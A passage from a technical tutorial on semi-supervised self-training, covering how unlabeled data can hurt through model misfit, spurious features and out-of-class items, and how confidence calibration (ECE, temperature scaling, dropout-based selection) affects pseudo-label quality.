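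A designer can estimate the teacher's error in each class by having people label a random sample of the pool. This is worth doing, but the sample can easily miss small groups. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nothing from a group that makes up 1% of the pool.

### When the model doesn't fit the data

Unlabeled data can do harm even when every cluster contains a single class, if the model makes wrong assumptions about the clusters. A mixture model, for example, describes the inputs of each class by a distribution, such as a round cloud of points, and fits all the distributions together. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) analyzed cases in which adding unlabeled data made classifiers worse. They traced the harm to bias, the part of a model's error that would remain even with unlimited data.

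Suppose a pool of animals has four equally common groups: large cats, small cats, large dogs and small dogs. On average, large and small animals differ by 10 units in size, and cats and dogs differ by 2 units in ear shape. Within each group, both measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5. The designer wrongly assumes that each species forms one round cluster.

With plenty of labeled animals and no unlabeled ones, the model centers one round cloud on the cats and the other on the dogs. The boundary runs halfway between the two ear shapes, and the model misclassifies about 2% of animals. With unlabeled animals, the model must also account for where the points lie, and the two clouds do this far better when one covers the large animals and the other the small ones. If unlabeled animals greatly outnumber labeled ones, the model moves to that split and its error rises to 50%. Collecting more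 unlabeled animals then makes the wrong boundary more stable. A model with two clouds per species would avoid this problem, and unlabeled animals would help it locate all four groups.

The same effect may explain why re-estimation made Merialdo's tagger worse, since predicting each tag from only the two before it is a crude model of English.

Nobody can confirm that a model's assumptions are exactly right, and in practice they almost never are. But a designer can train the model with and without the unlabeled data and compare the accuracy of the two versions on human-labeled examples kept out of training. Cozman and colleagues' analysis doesn't apply directly to most neural classifiers, which predict classes without modeling how the inputs are distributed.

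### Misleading features

A classifier can also start out relying on a feature that goes with the class in the labeled data but is unrelated to it in the unlabeled data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits whose color matched their class 95% of the time in the labeled images and was unrelated to it in the unlabeled ones. Self-training on the unlabeled images raised the network's accuracy on such images from 82% to 91%.

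They explain this with a linear classifier, which computes a score $t$ as a weighted sum of an input's features. The sign of $t$ gives the predicted class, and its distance from zero gives the confidence. When the classifier trains on its own label, they use the loss $e^{-|t|}$, which is highest at $t = 0$ and falls as confidence rises. They hold the overall size of the weights constant, so the classifier can't reduce the loss by scaling up every weight.

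Suppose the reliable features contribute 3 to an image's score. Without the misleading feature, the loss is 0.050. If the misleading feature adds 1 to the score for half of such images and subtracts 1 for the other half, the losses are 0.018 and 0.135, which average 0.077. Training therefore reduces the weight on the misleading feature. But if the reliable features contribute 0, the loss is 1 without the misleading feature and 0.37 with it, because either adding or subtracting 1 makes the classifier more confident, so training on these images increases the weight.

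Whether a student corrects or spreads its teacher's errors depends on which images have more influence on training. High average confidence does not guarantee correction. Chen and colleagues show this with a pool in which nearly all the images have extreme scores and a few have scores close to zero. The loss on the confident images is already so small that they hardly affect the weights, so the few uncertain images determine the direction of training, and the student comes to rely more on the misleading feature.

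Their theorem excludes such cases with two groups of assumptions. The reliable features must form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and no abrupt edges, so that enough images have moderately confident scores. The starting classifier must already perform reasonably well on the unlabeled data and must not depend too much on the misleading feature. Under these assumptions, self-training reduces the weight on that feature to nearly zero.

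In the experiments, too, self-training needed a reasonably accurate initial network. When color matched the class in 97% of the labeled images instead of 95%, the network started with 72% accuracy on images like the unlabeled ones, and self-training lowered this to 67%. Self-training can also introduce new errors even when overall accuracy improves. In a two-class version of the task, where accuracy rose from 94% to 96%, it corrected the network's predictions on 349 of the 10,000 test images but made 86 correct predictions wrong.

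Someone with only unlabeled images can't check the main assumption, that color is unrelated to the class in the pool, because doing so requires knowing the classes. The theorem also gives no guarantee when color matches the class in the pool as well. Co-training theory instead assumes that two sets of features are independent of each other within each class.

### How good the first model must be

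*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit limit on the starting error for a simple kind of data, in which two equally common classes form round clouds of the same shape, each densest at its center. If a linear classifier starts below the limit, self-training brings its error as close as desired to the lowest possible, without any more labels. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many unlabeled examples.

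The limit doesn't depend on how accurate the final classifier has to be. When the clouds are far enough apart, a number of labeled examples proportional to the number of features is enough to get below it. Labels are therefore needed only to find roughly the right boundary, and unlabeled data can then refine it.

But for normally distributed clouds, the theorem's constants limit the starting error to about 0.16%, or half that with the usual logistic loss. No classifier could be that accurate unless the centers of the clouds were nearly six standard deviations apart. Limits derived from proofs are often much stricter than necessary, and Chen and colleagues' network improved from a starting error of 18%. The theorem shows that a good enough start exists for this kind of data, but its limit isn't useful as a practical cutoff. A designer with real data can measure the starting error on human-labeled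 examples, but has no comparable way to find the true limit.

Repeated relabeling doesn't by itself cause confirmation bias. Frei and colleagues' classifier assigns new labels at every step, as Chen and colleagues' does, and under their assumptions it keeps improving. However, Frei and colleagues use a fresh batch of unlabeled examples at each step, so no wrong pseudo-label stays in the training set. The taggers that deteriorated over ten rounds relabeled the same text each round, with a model that was too simple for it.

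## Choosing the unlabeled data

The theory so far assumes that every unlabeled input belongs to one of the labeled classes, which is often untrue of real collections. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who wants to recognize ten people, has only a few photographs of each, and adds a large set of unlabeled photographs of faces, nearly all of them of strangers.

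### Items with no right label

A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the classes on its list, so it cannot output "none of these". Given a photograph of a horse, a cat-and-dog classifier must assign a probability of at least 0.5 to one of the two classes. If it assigns 0.97 to "dog", perhaps because of the long muzzle, the photograph passes a threshold of 0.95 and enters the training set labeled "dog". A threshold excludes horses only if the classifier gives both classes probabilities below it, and networks can assign very high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs.

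Once the network labels a horse as a cat or a dog, the horse affects training like any other wrong pseudo-label. But a cluster of horses has no correctly labeled members to counteract the wrong ones, because neither label is right. The damage can also spread to real cats and dogs. To fit thousands of horses labeled as dogs, the network may learn to treat long legs and a plain brown coat as signs of a dog, and then misclassify a long-legged brown cat.

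Such outsiders are one of three ways in which a pool can differ from the seed data:

- Unknown classes: the pool contains items that belong to none of the known classes.
- A different style or genre: the classes are the same, but the examples look or read differently, as fiction differs from news.
- Different proportions: half of the seed images show cats, for example, but only a tenth of the pool does, which can lead frequent classes to crowd out rare ones.

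### How much harm outsiders do

Oliver and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, to test the effect of unknown classes. They trained networks to distinguish its six kinds of animal, with 400 labeled images of each. They drew the unlabeled images from four classes and varied how many of those classes were animals. At 0% mismatch, all four were animals, and at 100%, the unlabeled images showed only airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of every method they tested, and some networks were less accurate than one trained on the labeled images alone.

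Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, report error rates for the same six animals and the same number of labels. Their method, UASD, averages the network's predictions over training, uses the averages as soft labels, and filters out unlabeled examples that probably fall outside the labeled classes.

| Error rate (%) at a class mismatch of | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
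|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 22.4 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| UASD | 20.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 22.5 |

Pseudo-labeling stopped helping once a quarter of the classes in the unlabeled data were missing from the labeled data. When the share was larger, it made results worse, but only by about two percentage points.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* that designs like this change two things at once. Because the pool stays the same size, each added image of an unseen class replaces one of a known class, and the loss of useful images might explain the rising error. They are right that the increase may not all be harm from the unseen classes. But losing useful images can only bring the error back to 24.0%, the figure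 with no unlabeled data. It cannot explain the further rise to 26.3%.

He and colleagues added outsiders to a fixed set of known-class images. The known classes were airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the outsiders were dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With 100 labels, the accuracy of pseudo-labeling fell from 67.7% without outsiders to 65.4% with all of them, still above the 61.7% for labeled images alone. The accuracy of FixMatch, a popular method that takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered image and trains on a heavily altered copy, fell from 61.2% to 36.5%. FixMatch usually helps, but in this setup it did not help even without outsiders, so the size of the drop may differ in other setups.

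The kind of outsider matters too. When He and colleagues added a fifth of the outsider images, all from one class, FixMatch reached 50.4% if they were frogs and 71.0% if they were trucks, so the trucks helped. Handwritten digits hurt plain pseudo-labeling more than any single class of CIFAR-10 outsiders did, leaving it at about 62% rather than about 65%. Zhao et al. (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, found that outsiders close to the classifier's decision boundary have a larger effect than those far from it. The two findings are compatible because a digit can look nothing like an animal and still fall close to the boundary, so a designer cannot judge the danger just by looking at the images.

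### A mismatch of genre that did not hurt

The results for parsers were much more encouraging. In *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) trained a parser and reranker on the Wall Street Journal and tested them on the Brown corpus, whose hand-parsed part is mostly fiction. The parser alone scored 89.7 on the Journal and 82.9 on Brown. Adding the reranker raised the Brown score to 85.2, and self-training on 2.5 million sentences from the Los Angeles Times raised it to 87.8. A parser and reranker trained on hand-parsed Brown sentences scored 88.4, so self-training on news closed about four-fifths of the remaining gap without any labeled fiction.

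Fiction and news use the same grammatical categories. Every sentence in the Los Angeles Times has a correct parse tree, the parser finds most of it, and what the parser learns about word combinations also applies to novels. By contrast, if a classifier's only labels are cat and dog, an unlabeled image of a horse has no correct label. The parser also had the reranker to help choose its labels, and an ordinary image classifier has no equivalent.

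In this experiment the unlabeled text resembled the seed data and differed from the test data. Text from the target genre was not clearly better. When McClosky and colleagues added the system's own parses of Brown sentences to its training data, the parser alone improved, but the score of the parser and reranker together fell from 86.6 to 86.1. They could not explain this. Perhaps a parser trained on news makes more mistakes when it labels fiction.

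Adding more news did not always help. For a parser trained on hand-parsed Brown sentences, adding 250,000 self-labeled news sentences raised the combined score from 87.4 to 88.1, but adding 500,000 raised it to 87.8. McClosky and colleagues attributed such declines to the news sentences overwhelming the more accurate hand-parsed ones, and suggested giving the hand-parsed sentences more weight.

### Detecting and dropping outsiders

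If out-of-distribution images cause the harm, the simplest way to remove them is to discard images on which the model's confidence is low. But Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli (2019) found in *RealMix* that a fixed confidence threshold stopped working during training, because their method pushes the network towards confident answers and most unlabeled images eventually passed. They instead dropped a set percentage of the unlabeled images at each step, choosing those with the lowest confidence.

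In a test modeled on Oliver and colleagues' design, RealMix's error rose only from 16.4% at no mismatch to 17.6% at full mismatch, while MixMatch, a related method without the filter, rose from 16.8% to 22.1%. Training on labeled images alone gave an error of 20.3%. At full mismatch no pseudo-label can be right, so RealMix's remaining advantage must come from something other than correct pseudo-labels, perhaps its heavier use of altered and blended images. The designer also has to choose what percentage of the unlabeled images to drop, usually without knowing how many fall outside the labeled classes.

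Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, trained separate detectors for outsiders. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the main classifier on the labeled images, together with one detector for each known class. The cat detector, for example, learns to separate cats from everything else.
2. Train the detectors on the unlabeled images as well, without pseudo-labels, by penalizing them when their probabilities differ between two random crops of the same image. A further penalty discourages undecided answers.
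3. After ten rounds of this, find the main classifier's top class for each unlabeled image. Keep the image only if the detector for that class gives it a probability of at least 0.5 of belonging.
4. Apply FixMatch to the images that remain, and repeat the selection in every later round.

Each detector has its own pair of probabilities, such as "cat" and "not cat", that add up to 1. This avoids the problem of the forced label because all the detectors can reject the same horse.

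Saito and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using its six animal classes as the known classes, its four vehicle classes as unknown ones, and 100 labels per animal class. The error was 30.5% with labeled images alone, 29.8% when FixMatch used the whole unlabeled pool, and 7.1% with OpenMatch. They also measured how often a detector gave a random vehicle image a higher outlier score than a random animal image, where guessing would score 50%. The network trained on labeled images alone scored 64.7%, FixMatch 60.4%, and OpenMatch 99.7%. FixMatch's lower score suggests that its network had learned to treat vehicles as animals.

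Vehicles are easy to tell from animals, however, and Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can struggle when outsiders resemble known classes.

### Weighting examples by their effect on the labeled data

Instead of deciding which images are outsiders, a designer can reduce the influence of any unlabeled image that seems to do harm. Researchers call a method "safe" if adding unlabeled data never makes the model worse than one trained on the labeled data alone. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, pursued this goal with two linked optimizations. A function with adjustable parameters $\alpha$ gives each unlabeled example $x$ a weight $w(x;\alpha)$, and the network's parameters $\theta$ minimize

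$$\sum_{\text{labeled}} \ell(x,y;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} w(x;\alpha)\,\Omega(x;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\Omega$ is a penalty on unlabeled examples, such as one for inconsistent answers. The outer optimization then chooses $\alpha$ so that the resulting network has the lowest possible loss on the labeled examples. Solving the inner problem completely for every $\alpha$ would take too long, so the program alternates between one small update to the network and one to the weights. Training still takes about three times as long as usual.

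Guo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 60 labeled images from six classes and 30,000 unlabeled ones. When 40% of the unlabeled images came from other classes, many earlier methods did worse than a network trained on the 60 labeled images alone. Even when more than 60% came from other classes, the weighted method still did better than that network. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

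They also proved that the weighted method is never worse than training on labeled data alone, but only as measured by loss on the labeled training examples. A network trained only on those examples already has the lowest possible loss on them by definition, so the weighted method can at best tie, which it could do by setting every weight to zero. Since a large network can fit a few thousand labels almost perfectly, a tie is weak evidence of the method's accuracy on new images.

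Even a real improvement over a weak baseline can mean little. Saito and colleagues left both this method and UASD out of their comparison because the two methods' published error rates, with 400 labels per class, were above 20%. Their own network reached an error rate of 20.0% with the labeled images alone.

*Fix-A-Step* (2022) applies a similar safeguard at each training step, ignoring the update from the unlabeled images whenever it conflicts with the update from the labeled ones. He et al. included Fix-A-Step, OpenMatch and UASD in their experiments with a constant supply of known-class images. They used 1,000 labels for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

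| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, no outsiders | CIFAR-10, all outsiders | CIFAR-100, no outsiders | CIFAR-100, all outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 24.1 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |

OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step did much worse than plain pseudo-labeling when all the outsiders were present. UASD hardly changed, but it had gained nothing from the unlabeled images in the first place. OpenMatch may have failed because of the choice of classes, since here the detectors had to separate trucks from cars and dogs from cats. It also had fewer labels than in Saito and colleagues' tests, which used at least 300.

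### Checking with few labels

Since no remedy works everywhere, a designer needs to test whether a particular pool helps. This takes more labels than it might seem. Oliver and colleagues point out that researchers often tune their methods on thousands of held-out labels while training on only 1,000. In practice, anyone who had those labels would train on them. For $n$ held-out examples, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives

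$$P(\text{measured error is within } p \text{ of the true error}) \ge 1 - 2e^{-2np^2}.$$

The bound requires about 18,400 examples to be 95% sure of the error to within one percentage point. It is cautious, but an ordinary estimate is also imprecise. With 240 held-out images, a tenth of the labels in the animal experiment, a measured error of 24% has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is more than the 2.3 points of harm from full mismatch in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' table. Comparing two models on the same images reduces the noise, but Oliver and colleagues found that it was still too large to separate the methods they tested when the held-out set was a tenth the size of the training set.

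Estimating how many outsiders a pool contains is much easier. If people label 200 random items and 40 are outsiders, the true share is probably between 14% and 26%. The known-class items from the sample can then join the seed data. Oliver and colleagues recommend drawing the labeled data from the pool like this, so that the labeled and unlabeled data have the same style and proportions.

Unlabeled images from outside the known classes may also be useful. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that training on these images with their true labels can help a network classify the known classes. When those labels are unavailable, the paper's method groups low-confidence images into extra classes.

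### Pretrained models

Most of these image experiments trained networks from scratch, which is no longer the usual practice. Oliver and colleagues had already found that a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large labeled image collection, and then trained on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 12.1%. The best method using unlabeled images had an error rate of 13.1%.

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for pools with unknown classes, using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, FixMatch reached 65.1% accuracy and the best method designed to handle unknown classes reached 82.8%. CLIP reached 87.7% without any training on the task and 91.7% after tuning on a few labeled images per class. This is a good reason to try a pretrained model before collecting a pool that may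 contain unknown classes. But CLIP never trained on the pool, so the comparison doesn't show whether images from unknown classes would harm a pretrained model that self-trains.

That question still matters, because *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that pretrained vision models can gain from unlabeled images if the method suits them. Two observations give some reason to expect outsiders to harm these models less, though neither tests this directly. Saito and colleagues note that ImageNet pretraining gives a network features that help it recognize outsiders. In one of their experiments, where a network trained only on labeled images could already detect outsiders fairly well, FixMatch cut the error from 20.9% to 12.9% despite the outsiders in the pool.

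Newer methods try to give outsiders correct labels. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, arrange the classes in a tree and assign an unfamiliar item to a broader category, so a horse could be labeled "mammal" instead of "dog". With 20 labels per class on a collection of plant and animal photographs, their method matched a fully supervised version. It also beat pretraining on unlabeled images followed by training on the labeled ones, so pseudo-labels for a mixed pool still helped. According to *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026), OpenMatch and several of its successors, which are also built to handle outsiders, assume that classes are equally common and perform poorly when the unlabeled data are imbalanced.

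## Measuring how far the model's confidence can be trusted

The teacher will mislabel some items even when every item in the pool belongs to a known class, and designers usually use a confidence threshold to keep those labels out of training. With a threshold of 0.95, a designer expects at least 95% of the selected labels to be right. That holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 70% of the selected labels are right, 30% are wrong, which is six times the 5% the designer allowed for.

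### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a network labels 1,000 images whose true classes are known:

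| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.115. A designer who sets the confidence threshold at 0.9 keeps the 500 answers in the top bin. Based on their confidence, the designer would expect 15 errors, but 75 of the answers are wrong.

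*CaliMatch* (2025) proves that the accuracy of the selected pseudo-labels is at least the threshold minus the calibration error. This error has to be measured on the selected pseudo-labels, because an ECE of 2% over the whole pool could come entirely from a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy in the tenth of the pool that passes the threshold.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for selection. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For selection to work, right answers must also tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

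### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the ECE of networks trained on a range of image and document datasets and found it was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%.

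Guo and colleagues explain the poor calibration by noting that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. They also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, but they did not claim to have shown causation.

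They also tested several repairs, and the simplest did best on the image tasks. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.74 at $T=2$. The designer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labeled examples kept out of training. Changing $T$ doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

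Temperature scaling is harder to use in self-training. Guo and colleagues fitted the temperature for CIFAR-100 on 5,000 held-out labels, more than many self-training experiments have in total, and assumed that these came from the same distribution as the test data. Temperature scaling also does little for discrimination. With two classes, it can't change the ranking of answers by confidence, so a threshold of 0.95 after scaling with $T=2$ selects exactly the same answers as a threshold of 0.997 before scaling. With more classes, the ranking can change, but the method isn't designed to improve it.

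### Newer networks

Overconfidence is no longer universal among image networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent designs were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. Underconfidence is less dangerous for self-training than overconfidence, because it makes a threshold discard correct labels but doesn't let in extra wrong ones. Discarding correct labels lowers coverage, the share of the unlabeled data that receives a pseudo-label used in training.

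Recalibration can increase calibration error if the pool differs from the held-out data. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of another recent network, EVA, by 3.4 points. This is probably because an underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence, while corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the network becomes overconfident.

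Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests, can make it overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from 2024 and 2025 before and after this tuning. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. This ECE was calculated over all four options, not just the top answer, so it isn't comparable with the figures for image networks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise reports that models, even small ones, are well calibrated before instruction tuning and often overconfident after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the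 same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the tuned models whether a given answer was correct. The models were on average 16 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from a user. A language model that screens its own pseudo-labels is likewise judging its own answers. Presenting the labels as a user's answers is an easy way to reduce this bias, and in these tests it lowered ECE by about 10 points on average.

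### Why self-training makes calibration worse

Self-training makes a classifier more confident in its top answer even when that answer is wrong, as with the cat labeled "dog". In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) examined this effect in FixMatch and two related methods. When the network gives different top answers for the lightly and heavily altered copies of an image, training can correct one of them. But after the early stages of training, the two answers agreed on more than 80% of the examples used, and training on those examples only makes the network more confident.

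Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the least certain pseudo-labels. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, the push on the difference between the raw scores is $1-p$, or 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6. An older method, which penalizes the entropy (overall uncertainty) of the answer, gives a push of only 0.1 at that point and none when $p$ is 0.5. Pseudo-labeling therefore quickly makes the model more confident in its early guesses, including the wrong ones.

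*CalibrateMix* (2025) reports that more than 13% of the pseudo-labels FixMatch used on CIFAR-100 were wrong even late in training. FixMatch usually accepts a pseudo-label only if the network's confidence is at least 0.95, so at most 5% of the accepted labels would have been wrong if the network were calibrated. In language models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that overconfidence grew with each round of three self-improvement methods, and that recalibrating afterward removed much of the error.

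The recalibration has to be recent. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that discourages overconfidence, on a language model that repeatedly trained on its own output. In this case, focal loss overcorrected and made the model underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.7% with an outdated temperature and 9.4% with a new one estimated without labels. Focal loss also made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and this improvement remained after rescaling.

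A designer who checks calibration on the seed data can miss the problem, because the network has trained on those examples. It gets nearly all of them right with confidence close to 1, so the ECE is near zero. Held-out seed examples give a fairer test, but they may not resemble the pool, and *C-Score* (2026) warns that confidence can then become an unreliable guide to which labels are right. High confidence in a pseudo-label also means little once the model has trained on that label.

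A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the selected examples before training on them. In the three-bin example, a sample of 100 from the top bin would contain about 15 errors. That would put the true accuracy between roughly 77% and 91%, below the average confidence of 97%.

### Requiring stable answers

Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, added a second test for each label. Their method, UPS, uses dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network. Designers normally use dropout only during training, but UPS keeps it on while labeling and runs every image through the network ten times. The standard deviation of a class's probability over the ten passes is its uncertainty $u$. For each class $c$ with probability $p_c$, the rule is:

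- Positive label ("this is a dog"): select if $p_c \ge 0.7$ and $u \le 0.05$.
- Negative label ("this is not a truck"): select if $p_c \le 0.05$ and $u \le 0.005$.

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.98 in half of the passes and 0.74 in the other half. The average is 0.86, but the standard deviation is 0.12, so UPS rejects the label. It would accept a label with a lower average of 0.80 if the probability stayed between 0.77 and 0.83 in every pass.

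If an image gets no positive label, UPS trains the network on its negative labels with the loss $-\log(1-p_c)$, which lowers the predicted probability of each excluded class $c$. These images would otherwise go unused. After each round, UPS relabels the whole pool and trains a new network from scratch.

Rizve and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on CIFAR-10:

| Error rate (%) | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
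|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 27.7 | 16.7 |
| All pseudo-labels | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| Selected by confidence | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Selected by confidence, calibrated with dropout | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| UPS without negative labels | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Full UPS | 8.1 | 6.4 |

Dropout helped more when it was used to reject unstable answers than when it was used to calibrate confidence. With 1,000 human labels, UPS selected 20,217 pseudo-labels in the first round, and 94.9% of them were right, compared with 77.4% for selection by confidence. After ten rounds it had selected 93% of the pool with 90.3% accuracy. About 4,400 of the selected labels were still wrong, more than four times the number of human labels.

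On CIFAR-100, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the first selected labels were 64% accurate without calibration, 77% accurate with it, and 83% accurate under UPS. These figures don't show how many labels each rule selected, so part of the advantage may come from selecting fewer. Rizve and colleagues acknowledge that some confidence threshold might work as well as UPS, but argue that it would be hard to find and would not carry over to other datasets. They chose their own thresholds using 1,000 additional labeled images, as many as the smaller experiment used for training, and kept them for most of the other tests. With a different network and 1,000 labels, UPS had an error of 8.0%, against 5.7% for ReMixMatch, which relies on heavily altered images.

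### Does better calibration improve accuracy?

*On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) replaces a network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. The method draws several sets of weights, averages their predictions, and accepts the pseudo-labels on which the predictions vary least. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, this raised FixMatch's accuracy from 56.4% to 59.0% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 36.6% to 33.1%. For UDA, a related method that uses soft labels, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 59.7% and ECE fell from 49.1% to 31.0%. With 10,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy did not change.

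Loh and colleagues also followed the networks through training. The ordinary versions improved at first, then became less accurate as their confidence rose and more of the accepted labels were wrong. In the Bayesian version of UDA, the accepted labels kept getting more accurate. The experiment shows both confirmation bias and its prevention, but it doesn't establish that calibration prevented the bias, because the Bayesian version also used much softer pseudo-labels, which may account for part of its large gain.

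The strong correlation they report between low ECE and high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a more accurate network will usually have a lower ECE, whatever made it more accurate. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, UDA's average confidence went from 93% to 91%, so nearly all of the 18-point fall in ECE came from the 16-point rise in accuracy.

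Mishra and colleagues limited confidence more directly by penalizing the model whenever its top raw score exceeded another by more than a set margin. They applied the penalty only where the predictions for the two altered copies already agreed. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced FixMatch's error from 31.3% to 27.6% and its ECE from 27.8% to 21.6%. Both figures were somewhat better than the Bayesian layer's. Mixup, which trains the model on weighted averages of inputs and labels, may also help calibration.

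### Calibrated scores can still give biased estimates

Researchers sometimes use pseudo-labels to estimate a quantity instead of training a classifier, such as the difference in income between members and non-members of a group. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that a confidence threshold can bias such estimates even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose half of a population has a 0.8 probability of belonging to the group and the other half has a 0.2 probability, and membership raises the outcome by 1. A threshold of 0.5 labels everyone in the first half a member and everyone in the second half a non-member. But 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are really members, so the measured difference is only 0.6. Kurbucz derives the general shrinkage factor for a regression with control variables:

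$$\kappa = \frac{E[a_{\text{hard}}\,a_{\text{soft}}]}{E[a_{\text{hard}}^2]}$$

Here $a_{\text{soft}}$ is the part of the probability that the control variables don't predict, and $a_{\text{hard}}$ is the corresponding part of the thresholded label. In the example, these are $\pm 0.3$ and $\pm 0.5$, so $\kappa = 0.6$. An analyst can calculate $\kappa$ from the unlabeled data before running the regression.

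In simulations with a true effect of 1, thresholding the classifier's probabilities at 0.5 gave an average estimate of 0.25, while an estimator that used the probabilities directly averaged 1.00. Raising the threshold to 0.95 and discarding uncertain cases didn't help, since it left only 57 of 3,000 examples and made the estimates extremely erratic. The error was much smaller on census data, where the classifier separated the groups well. With 2,000 labels, thresholding recovered about 92% of the full-sample effect and did better than using the probabilities, but a regression on the labeled data alone did better still. Kurbucz studied a single round of labeling, so these results don't include feedback from training on the labels.

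### Confident errors with a common cause

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes errors above the confidence threshold. If it labels 10,000 images with 97% confidence, about 300 of the labels are wrong. The ECE is zero whether those errors are scattered or all of one kind, like the long-haired cats labeled "dog".

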